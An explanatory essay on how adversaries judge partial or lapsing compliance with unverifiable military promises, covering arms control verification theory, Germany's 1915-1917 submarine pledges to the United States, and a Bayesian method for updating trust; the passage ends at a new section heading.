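# Partial and Inconsistent Compliance with Military Promises That Cannot Be Verified

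## What is partial compliance with a promise that cannot be verified?

States at war or in an arms race sometimes promise restraint, such as not bombing cities, not testing a weapon, or not sinking certain kinds of ship. Some then keep only part of the promise, or keep it for a while and then stop. Often no inspector can determine how much of the promise they have kept, so the adversary has to judge from outside whether this partial compliance is a reason to believe the promise. Trusting a false promise can lead to the loss of lives or territory, and disbelieving a true one can prolong a contest that both sides wanted to limit.

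No single literature covers this problem. Arms control scholars have written about verification, game theorists about promises and reputations, and historians about particular pledges, such as the Sussex pledge of 1916, in which Germany promised the United States that it would limit its submarine attacks on merchant ships.

A commitment is a pledge to act, or not to act, in a stated way. It is credible when the other side has good reason to expect the state to keep it. Credibility depends on the evidence the other side has, so a government can be sincere without being credible, or remain credible for years while lying carefully.

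Outside verification means checking by inspectors or instruments that the promising state has agreed to admit but does not control. Observation is what an adversary can learn without anyone's consent, for example from sunk ships, seismic waves or satellite images. A promise can lack outside verification and still be easy to observe. The Washington and London naval treaties, which limited large warships between the world wars, had no provision for inspectors. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain that the signatories could do without them because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could follow the work. Small excesses of tonnage would have escaped notice, but the British Admiralty thought any large excess would soon be discovered.

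Biological weapons are close to the opposite case. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. The Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, still has no standing international verification regime. How much an adversary can see therefore varies enormously among promises that are all called unverified.

### Four ways of falling short

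Compliance is seldom all or nothing. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, look back over earlier attempts to restrain weapons and place most agreements somewhere between success and failure. Even the Chemical Weapons Convention, which they count among the most effective, has had violators. A state can fall short in at least four ways (the examples are invented):

- In scope: an air force that has promised to spare all towns spares the capital and goes on bombing the ports.
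- In time: a government that has promised to test no missiles tests none for eight months, fires three in the ninth, and stops again.
- In rate: an army that used to shell a border town ten times a week promises to stop, and shells it once a week.
- Across units: four divisions obey a ceasefire and a fifth keeps firing.

Compliance is usually called partial when a government keeps only some of what it promised, and intermittent when it keeps the promise only some of the time. A single act that breaks the promise is a lapse, whether the government ordered it, tolerated it or did not know about it.

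These forms are harder to distinguish in practice than in theory. Someone in the border town who counts one shell a week cannot tell whether the whole army has cut its fire by nine tenths or one battery is ignoring its orders, though the two cases would support very different conclusions about the government that made the promise.

The two sides may also disagree about what the promise covered. Before the First World War, the European powers had outlawed poison gas only when it was delivered by projectiles. Germany released chlorine from canisters in its first large-scale use of the gas, at the Second Battle of Ypres, which Lamberth and Scharre describe as technically allowable. Anyone who had understood the rule as a ban on gas saw a flagrant breach. Lamberth and Scharre also find that complete bans have generally held better in wartime than rules that permit a weapon in some circumstances.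 Such disputes are probably part of the reason.

### What an adversary may fail to see

Sometimes the adversary cannot tell whether the act happened at all. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests, but seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley stresses that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The treaty the two sides signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

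In other cases, it is clear what happened but not who did it. A ship that blows up at sea may have hit a mine, and more than one navy may have mined the area. Daley distinguishes detection from attribution when he discusses possible limits on training runs, the long computations that produce AI models. Finding a hidden cluster of computers is a problem of detection, while determining which developer is behind a run spread over several firms or countries is a problem of attribution.

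An adversary may also know what happened and who did it without knowing whether anyone ordered it. Germany and Britain both entered the Second World War hoping to avoid bombing cities, and for a time both confined themselves to military targets. According to Lamberth and Scharre, German bombers flew off course in August 1940 and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler answered with the Blitz, ending the restraint. From the ground, a navigation error and an order to bomb London look much alike. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that states have imperfect control over their forces, and that rules a state can break by accident are harder to keep.

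The other side's future plans are the hardest thing to observe. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* opens with a meeting in a Miami hotel room in September 1987, where Ronald Reagan's advisers argued over how much verification a treaty on intermediate-range missiles should include. They disagreed partly about whether the new leaders in Moscow really intended to cooperate. Vaynman describes this uncertainty by supposing that an adversary has either high or low incentives to violate a deal. An observer is most uncertain when it puts the chance of high incentives at 50%, and is fairly sure what it faces when it puts that chance at 90% or 10%.

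Inspectors can often establish that an act happened and who did it, and they may sometimes find evidence of an order. They cannot determine what a government will decide next year. Inspection could therefore show whether a promise has been kept so far, but even full access would leave future compliance uncertain.

### Why verification is so often missing

Inspection could settle many doubts about compliance, but states do not readily agree to it. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is because the access that proves compliance also exposes a state's weaknesses.

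Their model has two states. One of them could arm in secret. The other watches, and can respond with war or by arming too. In each period in which the first state invests in arms it pays a cost *k* and has a probability *λ* of obtaining the new weapon. If it fails, the watching state detects the attempt with probability *τ*. A deal without inspectors, which Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, is possible when

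δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG

*S* is the value the two sides save by avoiding conflict and wasted arming, so it is also the most the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. *G* is what the new weapon would be worth to the arming state, beyond what that state would have after being caught and punished. *δ*, a number below 1, discounts the future. The left side is the reward a cheating state stands to lose, weighted by the chance that the cheating is detected, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating.

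Some invented numbers illustrate the condition. Let *S* be 10, *G* 40 and *k* 1, with almost no discounting. If the arming state has a 10% chance of success in each period, the watching state must catch about 22% of failed attempts for a deal to hold. If the chance is 20%, the watching state must catch about 62%. A weapon that a state can build quickly therefore needs much closer watching, which is one reason battleships were easier to limit than aircraft.

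Where a state's own spies and satellites fall short of the required level, inspectors could make up the difference, in what Coe and Vaynman call an open deal. They prove that if inspectors learned only whether the other side was complying, imperfect inspection would always be enough to support a deal. But real inspectors also see how bases are laid out, how full the stores are and how good the permitted weapons are, all of which is useful in a war. Access therefore has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the watching state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. For some weapons and some states, no level of access meets both requirements, so no deal is possible.

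Officials reason this way in archival records, which is better evidence for the theory than outcomes that merely match its predictions. Between the wars, France insisted on inspection for any limits on land and air forces, because a state could quickly convert civilian aircraft and call up conscripts. Britain, whose stocks of war material had run dangerously low, refused. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried that inspectors would expose the "bareness of the cupboard", which might have led France to doubt Britain's guarantee of help against Germany. Half a century later, the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and in any place, then concluded that it could not accept the same terms. The 1987 treaty became possible after negotiators agreed on narrower access, including a sensor at a missile factory that would identify banned missiles without revealing the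 details of others.

The trade-off is probably not the whole explanation. Vaynman's book adds that monitoring costs money, and that states that already expect each other to cooperate may see no need for it. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, emphasises domestic politics, because a treaty's opponents can seize on any remaining doubt and demand more access than the other side will grant. Coe and Vaynman reply that such opponents have this power only because the trade-off rules out the monitoring that would satisfy them. That seems right for some cases, but it does not easily explain opponents who raise their demands each time the other side meets them.

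*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, reports that nearly 40% of 128 agreements dated from 1817 to 2021, or roughly fifty, had no oversight of any kind. The team did the count in April 2026, during a two-day research sprint at Uppsala University in Sweden, using a database built by a working group at the university's Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament. They sorted the agreements into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, an independent body has rights of access and can confirm what states report. At the second, states report on themselves and nobody checks. At the third, the parties can only raise concerns with one another. The lowest level, with no oversight, was the largest group.

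The figure is a rough guide. The team gives no exact number, and it lists the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks of the 1970s among the achievements of independent inspection, although the resulting agreements relied on each side's own intelligence. The total also depends on what counts as an agreement. Vaynman's data, for example, contain about 225 since 1713. Unilateral promises, including many made in wartime, may appear in neither collection.

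How much verification an agreement gets depends on more than the danger of the weapons it covers. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), a companion analysis from the same sprint, scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on the strength of their verification, using features such as the depth of access and whether inspections are automatic. START I, the American–Soviet treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, scored highest, at 58.69, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but with many exceptions, which the team attributes to the politics of each negotiation. The team chose the weights used in the scoring, so the ranking is more informative than the exact scores.

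The low score of the Biological Weapons Convention is hard to reconcile with Coe and Vaynman's theory. Under that theory, states should reach no deal when outsiders can neither observe compliance well enough nor inspect it safely, yet states do make such promises. The model also treats arming as a yes-or-no choice, for simplicity, so it explains little about a state that keeps its promise most of the time.

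### Three readings of a mixed record

Without inspectors, an adversary has to rely on what the other side says and does. Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, distinguished signals from indices in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). According to Snyder's *Robert Jervis*, signals are statements of intention that an actor can make "on the cheap", while indices are evidence about its expected behaviour that is too costly to fake, or too much a part of what the actor is. Snyder treats this distinction as the origin of what later writers call cheap talk and costly signals.

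A promise of restraint is a signal, since any government can issue one. It is less clear whether the restraint that follows is an index. Restraint is hard to fake if it means giving up something a deceiver would badly want. But a state that had few submarines ready, or was short of bombs that month, gave up nothing by holding back, and a deceiver would have done the same. Actors can also manipulate indices, a problem Jervis studied, so an adversary cannot assume that restraint is honest just because it is an action rather than a statement.

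Suppose a state promises to stop attacking a certain class of targets, and over the next six months those attacks fall by four fifths. There are at least three possible explanations.

One possible explanation for partial compliance is that the leaders meant the promise and changed their policy, but had poor control over their forces. The leaders gave the order, but some of their forces misunderstood it, disobeyed it or made mistakes. The lapses would then probably cluster in particular units or in confusing conditions, and the leaders would probably try to stop them.

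The record may instead reflect a limited bargain, in which the state gave up less than its adversary supposed, or gave it up only for as long as it received something in return. The apparent lapses are then acts that the state never meant to renounce. There should be a fairly consistent distinction between these acts and the ones it avoids, and the restraint should last about as long as the benefit it receives.

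The promise may also be a deception. The state holds back while it builds more weapons, or while doing so keeps a third country out of the war, but it intends to resume the forbidden activity when that suits it. If so, it will probably lapse more often where observation is poor, and it will probably keep preparing for the forbidden activity.

These are expectations rather than findings, and six months of incidents may be too few to tell the accounts apart. A deceptive government can court-martial an officer for show, and a sincere one may leave an officer unpunished because it fears its own navy. Different accounts may also fit different parts of the same government, as when ministers mean the promise but admirals treat it as a pause and plan for its end.

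## How did the United States read Germany's submarine pledges of 1915 to 1917?

Germany made two submarine pledges to the United States, one in September 1915 after it sank the liner *Arabic*, and a wider one in May 1916 after it attacked the ferry *Sussex*. It kept both in part and dropped them on 1 February 1917. No American inspector sailed on a U-boat, but American officials could see which ships sank, and survivors could usually tell them whether the U-boat had given a warning. The American ambassador in Berlin, James Gerard, also heard a good deal about the quarrel between the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, and the navy.

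Both pledges concerned the prize rules, the customary law on capturing merchant ships. Abbatiello (2016) explains in *Atlantic U-boat Campaign* that these rules required a warship to stop and search a merchant ship, and allowed it to sink the ship only after providing for the crew's safety. Submarines were badly suited to this because they had no men to spare for a prize crew, had no room for prisoners, and were easy to ram or shell on the surface. Gay (2026), in *Germany Unleashes the U-Boats*, a collection of German documents, also describes Q-ships, British vessels disguised as merchant ships, which opened fire when a U-boat came up to inspect them. Obeying the rules was therefore risky, and a commander who broke them could often offer a plausible excuse.

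### The *Arabic* pledge and its lapses

On 4 February 1915 Germany declared the waters around Britain and Ireland a war zone, where its U-boats would sink enemy merchant ships without warning and neutral ships sailed at their own risk. Three months later U-20 torpedoed the liner *Lusitania* off Ireland, killing 1,198 people, 128 of them Americans. Six days later the American government asked for "a clear and full understanding" in *The First Lusitania Note to Germany* (1915). Germany answered that the liner had carried contraband, which was true, and ignored the complaint. On 19 August U-24 attacked the *Arabic*, killing three more Americans, and the United States threatened to break off relations.

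At the end of that month Gerard reported, in *The Ambassador in Germany (Gerard) to the Secretary of State*, that Bethmann had prevailed over Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, the navy secretary, and that Germany would probably offer something about regular passenger liners. He did not expect Germany to stop attacking freighters. The embassy's naval attaché expected skilful wording, regret and compensation, but no satisfactory guarantee. He believed Germany still hoped to take Calais, open the Straits of Dover to its submarines and crush Britain by blockade, and would not make a pledge that ruled this out. He thought the commander might honestly have taken the *Arabic* for a troop transport, but would also have known that the navy would support him if he was wrong.

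On 1 September 1915 the German ambassador in Washington, Count Bernstorff, promised that U-boats would not sink liners without warning them and saving the people on board, unless the liners resisted or tried to escape. On 5 October he disavowed the attack on the *Arabic* and reported stricter orders. A German government memorandum of February 1916, listed in the State Department's *Neutral rights*, refers to pledges on both dates. These dates are more reliable than the 18 September given in *Sussex Pledge* (De Santiago Ramos, 2015), which may come from the navy's decision that month to withdraw its boats from the waters west of Britain.

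U-boats went on sinking liners. On 4 September, three days after the first assurance, U-20 torpedoed the *Hesperian* off Ireland, and Germany suggested that she had struck a mine. In November a submarine flying the Austrian flag sank the Italian liner *Ancona*. The boat was German, but Washington did not know this and sent its demands to Vienna. At the end of December the British liner *Persia* sank in the Mediterranean with an American consul on board, and neither Berlin nor Vienna accepted responsibility. Washington could not prove at the time that Berlin had ordered any of these attacks.

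Germany also narrowed the pledge by reinterpreting it. In February 1916 it announced that it would treat armed merchant ships as belligerents, and on 28 February it claimed that its promises of the previous autumn had never covered such ships. Two days later, according to Abbatiello, the navy began a second campaign around Britain with 52 operational boats, under orders to sink merchant ships without warning but to spare passenger liners. In mid-March Gerard forwarded a semi-official notice from the Berlin newspapers that denied rumours of a postponement and described the campaign as "in full force".

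### The *Sussex* and the ultimatum

On 24 March UB-29 torpedoed the *Sussex*, a ferry crossing from Folkestone to Dieppe. Accounts of the casualties conflict. The modern introduction to Jagow's *Germany's Response to U.S. Ultimatum Regarding Unrestricted U-Boat Warfare* (1916) says several Americans drowned. De Santiago Ramos reports fifty dead and three Americans among the injured, and Abbatiello also reports three injured Americans. These last two accounts are more reliable on the casualties, so the attack that led to the more famous pledge probably killed no Americans. Rescuers towed the *Sussex* to Boulogne and the French navy repaired her, though many accounts wrongly say she sank.

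Germany at first denied the attack. On 10 April it acknowledged torpedoing a ship in the area but said it was a different one. By then American investigators had their own evidence. In its note of 18 April, reprinted in *The Submarine Issue* (1916), the United States declared the facts of the case fully established. Germany accepted responsibility only on 7 May, explaining that the commander had mistaken the ferry for a minelayer.

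President Woodrow Wilson's note of 18 April was an ultimatum. As The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1916) paraphrased it, he demanded that Germany both proclaim and "make effective" an end to its present methods against passenger and cargo ships. Otherwise, he would break off relations.

Bethmann's government ordered the navy back to the prize rules on 24 April, ten days before it told the Americans. In the meantime, Bethmann invited Gerard to the Kaiser's headquarters in occupied France. There the Germans gave him an extract from the log of a submarine commander who had let a ship go when he could easily have torpedoed it, because it was 120 miles from land and the crew might not have reached harbour. Gerard replied that he had read in that morning's newspaper of a U-boat sinking a ship at exactly that distance, in a storm, and leaving the crew to their boats. He was right to be unimpressed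 by the extract, since a government that chooses which logs to show can find a case of restraint whatever its policy is.

Foreign Minister Gottlieb von Jagow sent the German answer on 4 May. He spent most of it complaining about Britain, whose blockade Germany regarded as an illegal attempt to starve civilians. He denied that U-boat commanders sank ships indiscriminately, conceded that errors had occurred, and quoted a new order. From then on, merchant vessels inside or outside the war zone "shall not be sunk without warning and without saving human lives", unless they tried to escape or offered resistance. As a condition, Germany expected the United States to make Britain obey international law too. If that failed, Germany would face "a new situation" and reserve complete liberty of decision.

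### Lansing's comparison of the orders

Robert Lansing, the secretary of state, had suspected before the answer came that Germany was avoiding a frank declaration. When it arrived he compared the new order with the old ones, as the German note itself described them. The memorandum that Lansing, in *The Secretary of State to President Wilson*, enclosed with his letter has seven points, which all depend on how little had changed on paper:

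| Ship | Previous orders | New orders |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy freighter in the war zone | Exempt from the restrictions | Visit and search |
| Enemy freighter elsewhere | Visit and search | Visit and search |
| Enemy passenger ship | Visit and search | Visit and search |
| Neutral ship | Visit and search | Visit and search |

Lansing observed that the new order abolished the war zone, so the restrictions that had previously applied outside it now applied everywhere. He noted that a ship would lose its protection if it tried to escape or resist. He found the reference to resistance useful because only an armed ship could resist much, so the order seemed to cover armed merchantmen after all.

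Lansing also pointed out that, by Germany's own account, enemy passenger ships and all neutral ships already had the right to visit and search under the old orders. Only enemy freighters in the war zone gained anything, so he could not see how Germany could call the change a further concession to neutrals.

The rest of the memorandum concerns how the German navy carried out its orders. American complaints had chiefly been about attacks on passenger ships. If Germany regarded those attacks as consistent with its old orders, new orders in the same words would also permit them. Americans at sea would be no safer unless Germany stated frankly that it would apply visit and search in the customary way, and not as its submarine forces had been interpreting it. Lansing concluded that the note was not a declaration that Germany had abandoned its methods, because the two sets of orders were so similar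 and because of how the navy had carried out the first.

This argument is good because the *Sussex* was a passenger ship, and the orders in force when UB-29 attacked her already protected passenger ships. Either the commander had made a mistake or his superiors tolerated a loose reading of the rule, and repeating the rule would not help much in either case. In the covering letter, Lansing compared the note to a "gold brick" swindle, in which a trickster sells a gilded brick as solid gold. But he was still undecided. His first impression of the note had been bad, his second good and his third unsatisfactory.

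He may have undervalued the one change he found. Wilson's ultimatum had covered cargo ships, so protecting enemy freighters met an American demand. It also meant that a commander who torpedoed a liner in the war zone could no longer plead that he had mistaken it for a freighter, because the new orders required him to stop freighters too. But the excuses Germany had used or might have used, that the *Sussex* looked like a minelayer and the *Arabic* like a troop transport, were still available after 4 May, because a commander could still attack without warning any ship he judged through his periscope to be a warship.

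### Why Washington accepted

Wilson accepted the note anyway. The American reply of 8 May, the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Germany (Gerard)* (1916), treated Germany as having abandoned its old policy and said the United States would rely on a "scrupulous execution" of the new one. It rejected the condition about Britain. Lansing wrote that the United States took it for granted that Germany did not mean to make American rights depend on another government's behavior, and that it would not discuss the idea if Germany did, because responsibility in such matters was "single, not joint; absolute, not relative."

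Lansing had persuaded Wilson to remove expressions of satisfaction at avoiding a break from his draft. In a press statement that evening, which Wilson approved, Lansing said that the United States had no reason to quarrel with Germany "so long as she lives up to this altered policy". *Pirates' Reply to America*, a cable from Washington the day before, had reported more bluntly that Wilson was testing Germany's good faith, and that Lansing might ask to see the earlier orders to submarine commanders to compare them with the new ones.

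Accepting the German note required little trust. Americans would stop dying if Germany kept its word, and if it didn't, survivors would soon report it and the threat to break off relations would still stand. Acceptance might also strengthen the American position, because a later attack without warning would violate a written German pledge. Refusing the note would have brought on the break that Wilson wanted to avoid, even though Germany had conceded most of what he had demanded. This reconstruction goes a little beyond what Lansing and Wilson wrote, but it fits the reply, the press statement and the cable.

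The arrangement was weak because the two governments had agreed to different things. Germany had reserved the right to abandon the restraint it promised, but the United States had accepted the promise without that reservation, so each could later accuse the other of ignoring the text.

Gerard did not expect the pledge to last. By his own later account, he warned Washington at once that public opinion, Tirpitz and the conservative parties would force Germany's rulers back to ruthless submarine war, possibly in the autumn and at any rate about February or March 1917. The forecast was remarkably accurate, but he published this account after the event, so it should be read with some caution. His dispatches do show that he was worried early. In July 1916 he raised the remote possibility that Germany might sign an arbitration treaty with the United States, and added that it might then start submarine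 war. When he sailed home that autumn, an American reporter on the ship wrote that Gerard was coming to warn of preparations for submarine war.

He based the forecast on the political struggle in Berlin, which he had been following for months. Counting sinkings would not have led him to it. In a letter of early 1916, which the State Department later published, he wrote that the Junkers, Prussia's landed nobility, were attacking Bethmann and demanding unlimited submarine war, and that Tirpitz was stirring them up.

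### Nine months under the pledge

The new order first led many U-boats to stop hunting merchant ships altogether. Admiral Reinhard Scheer, commander of the High Seas Fleet, was so disgusted with the order that he recalled his boats and used them to support the fleet in the North Sea. Boats elsewhere, especially in the Mediterranean, kept attacking merchant ships. The quiet in the Atlantic that summer was therefore a poor test of whether commanders would obey the prize rules, because the navy had avoided having to apply them there by withdrawing the boats. It had done much the same after the *Arabic* sinking, when it moved its submarine effort to the Mediterranean.

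The real test of the pledge came in mid-October, when the restricted campaign resumed around Britain. That month U-53 crossed the Atlantic and sank several merchant ships off Nantucket, giving the crews time to leave. It obeyed the rules but also showed what a German submarine could do in American waters. Between 30 October and 2 December, the State Department raised eight disputed sinkings with Berlin, including those of the liner *Arabia* and the British steamer *Marina*, which a U-boat had torpedoed without warning, killing several Americans. When Gerard returned to Berlin, every official he met assured him that such cases were accidents and that Germany meant to keep its pledge. Washington protested but did not break off relations.

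Meanwhile, the tonnage sunk rose steeply. It was 83,000 tons in March 1915, the highest monthly figure in the first months of the war zone, according to a German count reprinted in the U.S. Naval Institute's *The Submarine Blockade* (1917). For the spring of 1916, Abbatiello gives the number of ships sunk instead of tonnage. From October 1916, the monthly total was just above 300,000 tons. Herwig, a historian of the German navy, puts February 1917 about 170,000 tons above January, which makes January roughly 370,000. The figures from February on are German figures from Abbatiello's article, and British counts differ from them by less than 5%.

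| Period | Sunk by U-boats | Rule for merchant ships |
|---|---|---|
| March 1915 | 83,000 tons | Sink enemy ships in the war zone without warning |
| March–April 1916 | 143 ships in two months | Sink without warning, but spare liners |
| October 1916–January 1917 | Just above 300,000 tons a month, perhaps 370,000 in January | Visit and search everywhere |
| February 1917 | 520,412 tons | Sink without warning |
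| March 1917 | 564,497 tons | Sink without warning |
| April 1917 | 860,334 tons | Sink without warning |

Germany had promised to change how its submarines attacked ships, not to sink fewer of them. A U-boat that stopped a freighter, put the crew into boats near land and then sank the ship was keeping the pledge, but it still added to the tonnage sunk. An American who judged the pledge by tonnage would have concluded that Germany was breaking it more each month, whether or not it was. Judging compliance requires knowing the share of ships sunk without warning, which none of these totals shows.

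The first of two rougher ways of judging compliance is to compare the disputed cases with all sinkings. By Herwig's figures, U-boats sank 458 ships in April 1917, averaging about 1,800 tons each. At that average, 300,000 tons a month is more than 160 ships, so eight American protests in just under five weeks is a small number. But the United States took up only cases that affected American lives or interests, so the true number of lapses was probably much higher.

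The other way is to look at what happened when the restriction ended. On Herwig's figures, sinkings rose by nearly half between January and February, and by April they had more than doubled. The number of boats barely changed, from 105 at the start of February to 107 in April, so most of the increase must have come from using them differently. If February is a fair guide, the prize rules had been reducing sinkings by around a third. That estimate may be too high, since the navy might have kept boats in port in January to have them ready, but the increase is too large for that to explain all of it. It seems fairly safe to conclude that restraint held, imperfectly, for most ships while total sinkings rose, and that Germany gave up sinkings its admirals badly wanted.

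### The decision in Berlin

Bethmann had resisted unrestricted submarine war because he expected it to bring in the United States. He called it a *Vabanquespiel*, an all-or-nothing bet that staked Germany's existence as a great power. In August 1916 Karl Helfferich, the interior secretary, warned that he saw "nothing but catastrophe" if Germany used the weapon then. At the end of that month, Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg and General Erich Ludendorff took over the army command. They were far more popular than the chancellor, and they came to favour unrestricted submarine war. Before Gerard sailed for America, he asked Bethmann to arrange a meeting with them, but Bethmann could not or would not. The Americans therefore dealt only with the civilians who had made the promise and had no access to the generals who would help end it.

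Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff, chief of the Admiralty Staff, calculated that if U-boats sank 600,000 tons of shipping a month for six months and frightened neutral ships away, the British economy would break down and Britain would have to make peace before American troops could affect the war. From February to July 1917, U-boats sank about 3.8 million tons of Entente and neutral shipping by the German count, slightly more than the 3.6 million he had called for. But Britain rationed food, put its merchant ships into convoys and fought on.

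On 8 January 1917 Holtzendorff, Hindenburg and Ludendorff agreed on a common position. The Kaiser's council met the next evening at Pless, in Silesia. Bethmann explained what American help would mean for Britain, and Hindenburg answered that the prospects for the submarines were better than they were likely to be again. The Kaiser sided with the navy. Bethmann did not agree, but he stopped opposing the plan. One of those present described this as an acceptance of the facts.

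Germany had already decided to break the pledge, but it remained officially in force for the next three weeks. The State Department's *German memorandum, submitted January 10, on the treatment of armed merchant ships* groups the memorandum, delivered the day after the council, with German explanations of submarine incidents from 1916. German diplomats were still explaining earlier lapses after their government had decided to break the pledge. On the afternoon of 31 January, Bernstorff told Lansing that unrestricted submarine warfare would begin the next day. The United States broke off relations on 3 February and declared war on 6 April.

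### A gamble by leaders with little to lose

Why would a government choose a course that it expected to bring in the strongest neutral country in the world? Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, argue that the decision made sense for Germany's leaders, whatever it did for Germany. In their model a leader wants only to stay in office, and does so if more than half of the *n* people who matter politically give their support. Let *x* be the outcome of the war for the leader's country, from 0 for the worst possible result to 1 for the best, and let *s(x)* be the probability that any one of these people supports the leader. The leader's chance of survival is then roughly

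u(x) = Φ[√n (s(x) − ½)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Plotted against *x*, this gives an S-shaped curve. A leader who expects a very bad outcome is on the flat lower part, where a somewhat worse defeat costs almost nothing and a better result could save everything.

Suppose, with invented outcomes, that *n* is 200, *s(x)* equals *x*, and the war is heading for an outcome of 0.3. The leader then has about a 0.2% chance of surviving. A gamble with equal chances of 0 and 0.6 has the same average outcome but raises the leader's chance of survival to about 46%. A leader in this position will take the gamble even though it doesn't improve the country's average outcome. A leader who expects to do well is on the upper part of the curve and will avoid the same risk.

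Goemans and Fey place Germany's rulers on the lower part. They had refused political reform and feared revolution if peace did not bring territory or indemnities to compensate the population for its sacrifices. By the end of 1916 they no longer expected to win such a peace on land. Britain could have prevented the gamble only by offering terms good enough for them to survive, and in the model such a concession is too large to be worth making when the outcome matters more to the gambler's supporters than to the other side's. British leaders, who expected to win and could reward their own workers by extending the vote, preferred to take the risk. David Lloyd George, the new prime minister, demanded full reparation in December although he knew that a submarine campaign might follow.

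The best evidence for this account is an exchange between Bethmann and the Admiralty. When he asked where Germany would be if the admirals were mistaken, they didn't defend their forecast but asked where he expected to be in the autumn if Germany had not used its U-boats and had to beg for peace. Goemans and Fey reject the idea that Germany meant to signal its resolve, because it had already launched such campaigns twice and backed down both times. They also find no sign that German leaders had suddenly lost faith in Britain's willingness to keep a peace settlement.

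The model fits some of the participants better than others. Bethmann, whose job was most obviously at risk, opposed the gamble longest, and Hindenburg was a national idol who might have kept his position after a disappointing peace. Holtzendorff's estimate also reads as if he thought unrestricted war would improve Germany's prospects on average. If so, a bad forecast explains the decision without any special theory of risk. Goemans and Fey also acknowledge that one case can illustrate a mechanism but cannot test it.

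If they are even partly right, though, an observer in 1916 would have learned more about the pledge's future from the land war than from the sinkings. Hans Peter Hanssen, a Reichstag member, wrote in his diary that December that the Junkers had asked Chancellor Bethmann in the spring how he would get an acceptable peace without submarines, and he had pointed to the offensive at Verdun. When they asked again in the autumn, after Verdun was lost, he had no answer.

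### A commitment or a delay?

The *Sussex* pledge can be read as a real commitment, which Germany kept for almost nine months and then abandoned when its circumstances changed, or as a way of stalling until Germany had enough submarines.

The second reading has some support. The operational submarine fleet doubled between March 1916 and February 1917. Hindenburg argued at Pless that the moment was favourable, and when Bethmann defended the decision to a Reichstag committee on 31 January, he cited the increase in submarines as one of the changes since the spring. De Santiago Ramos, too, thinks the pledge helped the German war effort, because U-boats could sink a great deal of shipping without a showdown with the United States.

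But the people who made the pledge were not secretly waiting to break it, as a delaying plan would require. Bethmann fought the submarine party until January 1917, and he also wanted something in return for his restraint. While settling the *Sussex* dispute, he told Gerard that he hoped Wilson would now take up the question of peace. The German parliamentary committee whose 1920 report Gay reprints concluded that Germany itself had instigated Wilson's 1916 peace move. The growth of the fleet is weaker evidence of a delaying plan than it looks, because Germany would have wanted more submarines for a restricted campaign as well. Bethmann's remark to the committee should also be discounted somewhat, because he was publicly defending a decision he had opposed in private.

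The delay theory describes the navy fairly well. Scheer withdrew his boats rather than use them under the prize rules, and Holtzendorff kept working out what the boats could do without those rules. Bethmann regarded the pledge as a commitment, but he had written a condition into it. Lansing's refusal to recognise the condition was sensible diplomacy, but Bethmann's commitment still depended on it. Bethmann had hoped for American pressure on the British blockade or a negotiated peace. By January he had neither, and he no longer had the political strength to keep the promise without them.

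## How much should restraint with lapses change an observer's mind?

Lansing and Wilson had to judge Germany by a mixed record, and they had no formal method for doing so. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, provides one. An observer still has to choose what to assume about an adversary, but can then use the rule to work out what follows from those assumptions, and some of the results are not obvious.

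Suppose the adversary belongs to one of two types. A sincere state intends to keep its promise, although its forces may sometimes break it. An opportunist keeps the promise only while that suits it, and plans to break it when breaking pays. The observer begins with a belief about which type it faces and writes this belief as odds. A 30% chance of sincerity, for example, means odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. After watching the adversary for a while, the observer updates the odds:

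new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability that a sincere state would produce the observed record, divided by the probability that an opportunist would. A ratio above 1 raises the observer's confidence that the state is sincere, and a ratio below 1 lowers it. The number of lapses therefore means little on its own, and even a record with many lapses is evidence of sincerity if an opportunist would probably have lapsed more.

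### One lapse in eight months

In a hypothetical case, an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that its adversary is sincere. The observer expects a sincere state to lapse in 10% of months and an opportunist in 40%, and it treats the months as independent. Over eight months, it sees one lapse.

The lapse could have come in any of the eight months, so the probability of such a record is:

- for a sincere state, 8 × 0.1 × 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.383
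- for an opportunist, 8 × 0.4 × 0.6⁷ ≈ 0.090

The likelihood ratio is about 4.3. Multiplying the old odds of 0.43 by this ratio gives new odds of about 1.83. The observer's confidence in the adversary therefore rises from about 30% to about 65%, even though the adversary has broken its promise.

An opportunist is four times as likely as a sincere state to lapse in a given month, so a lapse divides the odds that the state is sincere by 4. A sincere state is 1.5 times as likely as an opportunist to go a month without a lapse (0.9 against 0.6), so a clean month multiplies those odds by 1.5. The observer saw seven clean months, and four are enough to outweigh one lapse.

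The observer's final estimate depends heavily on its starting estimate. With the same record and the same lapse rates, an observer that started at 5% would end at about 18%, and one that started at 60% would end at about 87%. Two governments can therefore interpret the same evidence correctly and still disagree.

The assumption that months are independent also matters. If lapses come in bursts, perhaps because one reckless commander is at sea for half the year, eight months provide less evidence than eight independent tests would, and the observer should change their mind less, whichever way the evidence points.

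The lapse rates are the hardest numbers to estimate. An observer might infer a sincere government's rate from how often the same forces disobey orders their government plainly wants them to follow. The opportunist's rate is harder to infer because it depends on a plan the opportunist is trying to hide.

### When half the lapses stay hidden

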